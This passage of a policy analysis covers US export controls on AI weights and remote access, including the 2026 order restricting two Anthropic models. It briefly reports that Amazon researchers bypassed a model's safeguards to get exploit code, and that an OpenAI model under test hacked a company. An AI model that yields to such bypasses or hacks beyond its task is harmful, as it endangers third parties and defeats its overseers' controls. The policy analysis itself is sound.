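Developers lose control of weights once they publish them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The download is a poor chokepoint. Export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which Just Security argues would destroy the core of open access.

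Hardware is the most obvious thing to control, because a large open model needs data-centre chips whose export the United States already restricts. Chip controls do not stop people from running small models, however. NTIA noted that some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only a few hundred million parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle. It suggested that restricting physical materials might work better against the dangers of such tools than restricting the models.

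Export law can also cover work that people do with an open model. The 2025 rule covered private versions of open models that had undergone enough further training. An older rule requires a licence to knowingly provide services that assist certain weapons programmes, even if those services are based on an open model.

Export controls could also cover the model's answers. According to Just Security, existing law can clearly apply to them, because ITAR defines technical data by its function. This might affect an American company that runs an open model for foreign customers. It would do little to stop a foreigner who runs the downloaded weights on a computer at home, because no one in the United States sends that person anything.

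All of these controls are narrower than a control on the weights. They may stop a foreign company from serving an open model to millions of people, but they are much less likely to stop a small group that needs only one copy and a few processors.

### Paid access and mass-market software

Most people use closed models through a subscription or an API, and these services resemble mass-market software. Anyone with a payment card can usually buy one, the customer needs no help from the supplier's engineers, and the supplier often knows little about who the customer is. In the 1990s, these were good reasons to control a word processor with a password function less strictly than a custom-built cipher system.

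Customers receive a copy of a mass-market program, but they use a paid model remotely, and BIS's opinions on cloud computing left remote use largely outside the EAR. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, BIS has also traditionally understood the "release" of technology as the transfer of something like source code. Paid access therefore did not need a mass-market exemption and was already freer than mass-market encryption, which for years had to pass a technical review before export.

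The government departed from this position in June 2026, when it treated access to two of Anthropic's models as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls that claim novel.

The practical reasons for leniency also apply less well to paid access. After Netscape had distributed millions of browsers, neither the company nor the government could take them back, so controlling further copies achieved little. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can record what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. This makes government control less necessary, since the company can deal with much of the misuse itself, but also far easier to enforce, because an order to one company can end everyone's access in a day.

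The mass-market encryption that foreigners could buy was weak for most of the 1990s, so officials could tolerate wide sales. AI subscribers, however, can often use one of a developer's most capable models, subject to safeguards. The argument for leniency based on the limited capabilities of consumer products therefore does not apply to AI models.

A closed model that customers buy as a file and run on their own machines would more closely resemble mass-market software. BIS would have to treat each sale abroad as an export of weights, and buyers could copy the file or try to remove its safeguards. Under the 2025 rule, a developer would have needed a licence to sell a model above the threshold this way to customers in most of the world.

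## Why the weights rule was withdrawn, May 2025 to November 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the January rule. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told enforcement staff not to apply it. But the licence requirement for weights stayed in the published regulations for another 18 months, until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026.

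In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements, held back American innovation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In another statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. The 13 May announcement does not mention model weights, and the three guidance documents BIS issued that day all dealt with chips.

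### Eighteen months without enforcement

Many readers took the announcement to mean that the rule was gone. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported it that way, but the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) told clients that the rule was still in effect. The government published one version of the text in which Commerce had "announced" a rescission and another in which it had "initiated" one. "Initiated" was more accurate, because an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one.

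Exporters still faced legal uncertainty. Suppose that in August 2025 a developer gave a Brazilian company a copy of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. BIS had said it would not enforce the rule, but the published regulations still required a licence. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a later administration could in principle have acted until August 2030. Pillsbury thought the developer could argue that it had relied on the announcement. The firm also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which bars companies from proceeding with a transaction when they know a violation has occurred. A hosting firm that knowingly stored the Brazilian company's copy might therefore have been at risk too.

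Felice Laird, a compliance consultant who had worked at Commerce, told a government advisory committee in June 2025 that she would still advise clients to follow the published rules, noting that senior officials had promised tougher enforcement and higher penalties. Her clients were mostly smaller companies, which could not easily afford a mistake. At the same meeting, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, said some companies had heard that they could still use the rule's new licence exceptions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025). If so, the rule's permissions stayed in effect for a time after its prohibitions had ended.

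In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted the withdrawal to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send new rules to both houses before the rules can take effect, and Congress can then vote to disapprove them. Commerce answered that it had only begun to rescind the rule and that its instruction to staff was a matter of enforcement discretion.

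In its May 2026 decision, GAO accepted the first point but rejected the second. Agencies can choose which violations to pursue, and GAO had earlier allowed the Education Department to suspend penalties for missed student-loan payments, but those borrowers still owed the money. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside an entire rule for everyone, with no end date, and had told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Congress could have voted to disapprove it, but the resolution would have needed the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

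On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House's regulatory reviewers a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", but it withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the project as rescinding "portions" of the January 2025 rule and adding a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI. BIS did not publicly explain the withdrawal at the time.

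The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the January 2025 rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which was mainly about chips in foreign data centres. BIS stated there that the rule "has never been enforced". *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, lists the provisions on weights that BIS deleted: the code 4E091, the worldwide licence requirement, the exception for companies from listed allies, the foreign direct product rule, the red flag for cloud providers and the definition of "model weights".

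However, BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The bureau therefore chose which parts of the old rule to keep. It could have kept the weights control too, but the summary of the new rule does not mention weights or explain why they no longer needed a licence.

### Objections to the chip quotas

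Nearly all the recorded opposition concerned chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the affected chips, had opposed the rule since its announcement, Nextgov reported. Chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against it for months, warning that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers if paperwork delayed American parts, according to the news site TechRound. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the rule, arguing similarly that other countries would buy "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology.

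The large cloud companies also objected to a limit on where they could build data centres. An American company that wanted approval to build beyond the national quotas had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the listed allies, however much demand it had from customers elsewhere.

Foreign governments objected to their place in the ranking. Poland, for example, was ranked below Germany, although both belong to the European Union's single market. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to become major AI powers and needed many more chips than a quota might allow. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) connects the withdrawal with American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

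### Objections to the weights control

AI developers also criticized the rule. The law firm Wiley Rein (2025), in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance*, mentions pushback from AI industry leaders and from allies. But objections specifically to the weights control are hard to find. Gayed makes one, calling it overreach for regulators to police "mathematical weights stored on servers across the globe". He wrote this after the repeal, in an article recommending Nvidia's shares.

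One likely reason for the silence is that the control affected very few companies. Few models were known to have passed the threshold by mid-2025, and the exceptions let American developers carry on most of their usual business. Chip quotas, by contrast, threatened sales that companies expected to make that year.

The government's three reasons therefore fit the weights control unevenly:

- **The burden on companies** was heavy for chip exporters, who faced quotas, certificates and licence applications all over the world. For weights it fell on a handful of rich developers that already had commercial reasons to guard their models.
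- **Harm to foreign relations** applied to both. On paper a Brazilian or Indian company was worse off with weights than with chips, since BIS presumed it would refuse the weights and offered no quota. In practice such a company could use the same model over the internet, whereas a country that wanted its own data centres had no easy substitute for the chips.
- **Harm to innovation** is the hardest to judge, because BIS gave no example. Foreign companies would have lost the chance to run and adapt the best closed models on their own machines, but hardly any developer was offering them that chance.

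The two controls also overlapped. The red flag for cloud providers discouraged them from training large models for Chinese customers, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that the withdrawal removed this obstacle. BIS partly restricted such training again on the day it announced the withdrawal. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), it warned exporters that they might need a licence for chips if they knew the chips would be used to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model, even a very large one.

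### The rule's defenders

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was one of the few people to defend the weights control by name. Reacting to the repeal, he called the rule "an important step forward" and credited it with keeping both chips and powerful model weights from adversaries and their trading partners (MacKenzie, in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*). This praise was premature because no company had yet had to comply. Carson argued more convincingly that the government still had to stop leaks of American technology, whichever rule it chose.

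Three weeks before the withdrawal, the lobbyist Hoefer (2025) offered a more qualified defence of the rule in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*. He considered it an imperfect but careful attempt at balance, and feared that the new administration would replace it with something harsher. According to Hoefer, some of the pressure for change came from people who wanted a harsher regime because, they argued, model weights could leak and adversaries could adapt American models for malicious purposes.

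In January, BIS had justified the control by arguing that a thief who copies a model's weights keeps its abilities permanently. Nobody in the government publicly answered this argument, and the critics' main arguments did not address it. Chinese chip makers may well gain from American quotas, but that does not affect whether a data centre in Brazil can keep model weights secure.

### The two reversals compared

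The withdrawal followed the same broad course as the encryption case, only faster, but the details differ considerably. Both times, the government required licences to export files that are easy to copy, the industry predicted that foreign competitors would take the business, and the government gave way.

| | Encryption, up to January 2000 | Closed model weights, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | More than seven years after the 40-bit agreement, and a long period before it | None |
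| Court rulings | Several, including a Ninth Circuit decision against licensing that the court later withdrew | None known |
| Evidence of foreign supply | Surveys that found 264 foreign products in 1993 and 805 in 1999 | Warnings about Chinese substitutes. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold. |
| Losses | Known losses of $160 million in 1993, and estimates of potential losses in the tens of billions | No known estimate for weights |
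| Congress | Committees approved competing bills, none of which passed | Seven senators asked for withdrawal, and one later challenged how Commerce had done it |
| Who changed the policy | The administration that had run the controls since 1993 | A new administration, within four months of taking office |
| What replaced it | A licence exception for most products, with technical reviews and some reporting | No general control on weights |

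The row on who changed the policy matters most. Outsiders can usually learn something about how a policy worked when the people who defended it abandon it, but much less when a new government drops its rival's unfinished rule. The Clinton administration reversed itself in 1999. Its officials had defended the encryption controls for years, and gave them up in stages after key recovery had failed and electronic commerce had grown. The Trump administration had never supported the weights rule, which its predecessor had issued a week before leaving office, and Kessler rejected it in his statement as one of the Biden administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive" policies.

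The evidence on foreign supply also differed in kind. Walker's researchers had bought foreign encryption programs, whereas the senators in April 2025 were predicting what buyers would do if the rule took effect. Their prediction may have been right, at least for chips, but the rule was withdrawn before anyone could find out.

The withdrawal of the weights rule also went further than the relaxation of the encryption rules in January 2000, even though BIS had considered the danger from a leaked model grave enough in January 2025 to justify windowless server rooms. After the 2000 change, the government still reviewed most encryption products before their first export, so it kept learning what companies sold. After November 2026, a developer could send closed weights to a company in Brazil without a licence under 4E091 and without telling anyone, though the EAR's older controls on dangerous uses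 and users still applied.

The government was still interested in controlling AI models. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes how fears about hacking led to the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models. The unenforced weights rule was still in the regulations then, but it would not have helped against remote use.

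### What the withdrawal can show about weight controls

The withdrawal is reasonable evidence that a control is politically vulnerable when it has no statute of its own, is issued in an outgoing administration's last week, and is tied to unpopular chip quotas. A separate rule on weights might have attracted less hostility in May 2025. It might still have been withdrawn later, since BIS had 18 months to find a way to keep the weights control and chose to keep other parts of the rule instead.

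The episode provides almost no evidence on whether licensing weights works. An enforced rule would have produced licence applications, refusals, yearly assessments of data centres and perhaps a few prosecutions. Researchers could then have studied how much the storage conditions cost, whether sites that met them were harder to steal from, and whether foreign customers went elsewhere after a refusal. In the encryption case, people argued over such facts for years and still disagreed about the size of the losses.

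The 18 months without enforcement are not a fair test of having no control, because some companies may have followed the published rule anyway, as Laird advised. Developers also had their own reasons to keep valuable weights at home, and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it. Knowing whether a closed model leaked in that time would not settle whether the licence requirement was necessary or could have prevented a leak.

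## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the control of remote access

The January 2025 rule controlled only copies of the weights, so customers almost anywhere could use a closed American model over the internet. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models at all.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

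On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests about computer security, including harmless ones. Mythos 5 blocked fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, it needed an "individually-validated license" to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the order, a foreign person was anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which included an engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's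 offices. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson of Reuters, reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

Individual licences suit a shipment of chips to one buyer. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to its model, so the licence requirement amounted to a ban. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

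On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

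### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave several reasons for the order. One official told Axios on 12 June that another company claimed to have bypassed the models' safeguards, and that the administration had asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness.

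In the letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The official who spoke to Axios added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks. This reasoning resembles the National Research Council's 1996 argument that encryption controls could "buy time" for the intelligence agencies.

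Restricting access by nationality is a poor way to deal with a faulty safeguard, because an American who knows how to bypass the safeguard can do the same damage as a foreigner. The restriction better addresses the worry about foreign intelligence services, although their agents could use an American's account. The order dealt with the faulty safeguard only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality and had to block everyone.

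Anthropic answered that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the weaknesses Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. All eight models the company tested on producing the demonstration code succeeded, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

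Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before the order and those in place after it, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Neither side has released CAISI's findings. Anthropic's tests covered only the reported bypass, so they do not rule out a more serious one.

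The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report.

Some commentators suspected that the order was politically motivated. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other developers' models with similar hacking abilities, which gives the suspicion some support. But officials met the company almost daily and lifted the order within three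 weeks, which suggests that punishing it was not their main aim.

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* presents these commitments as the condition for lifting the order.

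### The two legal authorities

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One of them, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

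Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. The section applies to listed countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered all foreigners worldwide. The government could defend this scope by arguing that users can easily disguise where they are. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the section worldwide, but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

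On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials designate an emerging technology, and whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required, because is-informed letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global (2026)). This is the usual practice for such letters, but it does not explain why the separate process in section 4817 did not apply.

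### Is access an export?

Both provisions cover only exports, re-exports and transfers, and a customer of Fable 5 never receives the model. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the provider sends no technology or source code. The order therefore conflicted with the department's own advice, which BIS had not withdrawn and still had on its website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

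For foreigners inside the United States, the department would have to show a deemed export, which requires the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5's answer to a user's question reveals nothing directly about the weights, the architecture or the code.

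The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. An expert can partly do this, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that if such laborious reconstruction does not count as a release, distillation should not count either.

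This is a good argument for users inside the country, but it does not help those abroad, because sending object code out of the United States is an ordinary export. For them, BIS's 2014 argument that only processed data crosses the border is better. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so at most it would justify limits on heavy users.

The government could argue more plausibly that the model exports technology through its answers. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user certainly receives it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this reading arguable, and BIS had noted in 2014 that a cloud service might still export technology. However, this argument supports a licence requirement only for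 dangerous answers. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without saying which answers were controlled or which items they would help to build. Rozenshtein argues that the department could justify a complete ban only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users, which was the point in dispute.

Anthropic also had a weaker argument. The essay suggests that Fable 5 might fall under the EAR's exclusion for published software because so many people used it. But if customers do not receive the model when they use it, selling them access does not publish it.

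American law can restrict a service directly, as Treasury's sanctions do. Treasury's rules on Russia already cover some cloud services under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That statute exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers, and has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

On balance, the case against treating all access as an export is stronger under June 2026 law. The policy case for controlling access is better than the legal one, because a foreign government that uses a model capable of serious harm over the internet may get most of the benefit of having a copy.

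### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would give BIS clearer authority by adding remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The sponsors mostly discussed Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the definition covers any item subject to the act, so it would probably include a model on a server. It could also cover a foreign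 engineer's use, from San Francisco, of a model running in Virginia.

One supporter told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text the House passed lists no countries. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval. Since an is-informed letter is not a regulation, the duty to inform the committees would probably not apply to another order like the June 2026 one.

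Critics of the June order used the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the debate that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", and the Democrat managing the debate said the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A bill that only one chamber has passed is fairly weak evidence of what an older statute means, because legislators sometimes want to clarify a power that already exists. This bill carries more weight because BIS had given companies the same interpretation for years.

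The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee, where The Lobby and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still list it. FDD Action, an advocacy group, urged the bill's passage in late June, while the order against Anthropic was in force. Its statement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), describes the bill as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using chips they are not allowed to buy.

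Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A measure that covers only chips would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

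### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order without challenging it in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The American company had built its legal software on Fable 5 and employed developers who worked from Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web (2026)).

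Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports, and that the model and its answers were informational materials.

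Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's own lawyers. No judge had ruled on whether access is an export. Phil Karn's encryption lawsuit ended in much the same way in 2000, but it had lasted more than four years, so judges had ruled on some of his claims.

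### Shipped programs and hosted models

Nobody could recall an encryption program after its sale, so officials had to decide before the first export and had a strong reason to refuse or delay when in doubt.

Regulators have more room for error with a hosted model because they can let a developer release it and then stop its use if they discover a serious danger. This weakens the case for requiring a licence before release, but it also makes a hasty order easier to issue. When officials mistakenly refused a licence in the 1990s, the vendor usually lost one sale or one product's foreign market. In June 2026, every customer in the world lost access to a working service on the evening of a Friday, after a letter sent that afternoon.

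The nationality rule also restricted more activity inside the United States than the 1996 encryption rules had. Those rules required websites offering encryption software to check each computer's location but not the user's citizenship, and they mostly let people share encryption code with foreigners inside the country. Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship or residence status of each person behind an account, which it could not determine from an internet address.

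Such checks are even harder when businesses build a model into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a sales or programming tool might automatically send requests to a restricted model. A foreign employee could then use the model unknowingly, and the developer would see only the American employer's account.

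Rozenshtein pointed out that the order might also shut out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The 2025 weights rule had avoided this problem by exempting permanent employees of American and allied companies, whatever their nationality. Lutnick's second letter did something similar for Mythos 5 by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. A developer can check a list of approved organisations far more easily than the nationality of every user, but such a list works only for a model with few customers.

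The 1990s encryption rules and the 2026 order both affected Americans whom the government had no legal power or stated wish to restrict. Most American users of Netscape's browser used the export edition, which had weaker encryption. In 2026, Americans lost all access to the models for less than three weeks.

### Controlling weights without access, or access without weights

A licence requirement for weights and one for access protect against different dangers, as the following comparison shows.

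| Danger | Weights controlled, access open | Access controlled, weights free to move |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign user bypasses the safeguards of a hosted model | No direct effect. The developer must detect and block it. | Prevents it if the provider can identify foreign users |
| Someone with a copy removes its safeguards | Less likely, because fewer people have copies | No effect |
| A foreign laboratory trains a model on the answers | No effect | Harder, though the laboratory may use other people's accounts |
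| A hostile government obtains the weights | Less likely, but a licence rule cannot stop a determined thief | No effect |
| Officials need to end all use of a model at once | Possible while the developer and its hosts hold every copy | Impossible once others have copies |

Controlling weights while leaving access open makes sense if the developer's safeguards and monitoring work reasonably well. Foreign customers can use the model, and the developer can still repair a safeguard. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, took effect for every user of Fable 5, but Anthropic could not have added it to a copy that a foreign company was running on its own machines. But if the safeguards fail, a control on weights does not keep foreign users from the model's most dangerous abilities.

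Restricting access to a model is much less useful if its weights can move freely. If Anthropic had given a copy of Fable 5 to a company in Brazil before 12 June, Lutnick's letter would have required a licence for further transfers, but the company could have gone on using its copy. The order worked because Anthropic and the cloud companies that host its models had kept the weights under their control. Since BIS removed its general licence requirement for weights in November 2026, developers' own commercial interest has been the main thing keeping weights in place.

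Neither control achieves much if a comparable model is available elsewhere. Anthropic pointed out that other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had found, the same argument about foreign availability that encryption companies made in the 1990s. The order could have protected only abilities that were unique to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so the government had a stronger reason to restrict Mythos 5 than Fable 5.

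### What followed the order

Most of the government's known actions since June have taken forms other than export orders. On 2 June, before the dispute, the President ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June another developer, apparently OpenAI, initially limited new models to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, without an export order. It described the limit as short-term.

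Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. When a member asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A voluntary review backed by that threat resembles the informal talks that encryption vendors held with NSA in the 1990s.

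Some members of Congress wanted an explicit power instead. In July, after an OpenAI model under test hacked a technology company, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). Lieu had also signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's order, but one can want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model and still object to how it did so. Anthropic took a similar view, supporting a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

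Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement in BIS's November rule on remote access applies to the chips. The rule therefore does not rely on the legal theory behind the June order, and BIS did not have to claim that using a computer over a network is itself an export. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, whereas Lutnick had issued the June order without an interagency review.

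Commerce could still try another is-informed letter, because no court has rejected its reading of the law and Congress has not limited the power. Because these letters are private, the public might never learn of one that delayed a model before its release, although it would quickly notice one that shut down a popular model. Mayer Brown suggested a more open method: BIS would publish technical criteria under a temporary classification, so that every developer knew which models might need a licence.

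## Foreign open-weight models and China's own controls, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic answered the June 2026 order partly by pointing to a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, much as encryption companies pointed to foreign cipher programs in the 1990s. Open-weight models from Chinese developers are now the nearest equivalent of those programs.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, a week after BIS imposed its worldwide licence requirement on closed weights. R1 caused great excitement, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used it for economically valuable work. By the summer of 2026, in their view, two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, could do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks on which Anthropic had built annualised revenue of more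 than $65 billion.

Moonshot released K3 in July and announced its successor, K3.1 Pro, in October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it scored 55, against 53 each for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

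*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days, counting back from the public release of each open model's weights to the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. It used scores from another Artificial Analysis index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
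|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | 175 |

Each of the three Chinese models came closer to the frontier than the one before, but three releases are too few to establish a trend, and Meta had already come within 71 days in 2024. A model's gap to the frontier is also smallest on the day it comes out. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December, and K3 was roughly half a year behind by the time its successor appeared. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lead is longer.

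The size of the gap depends on the benchmark. K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.1 on the index that Willison cites but only matches it on Raschka's. It does much worse on Agent Arena, which ranks models by signs of success and failure in real users' sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Wen Zhou (问舟, 2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* that, after more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was the best open model but 13th overall.

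Open models trail further in cybersecurity, the ability that led to the June order. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. In October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which was before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

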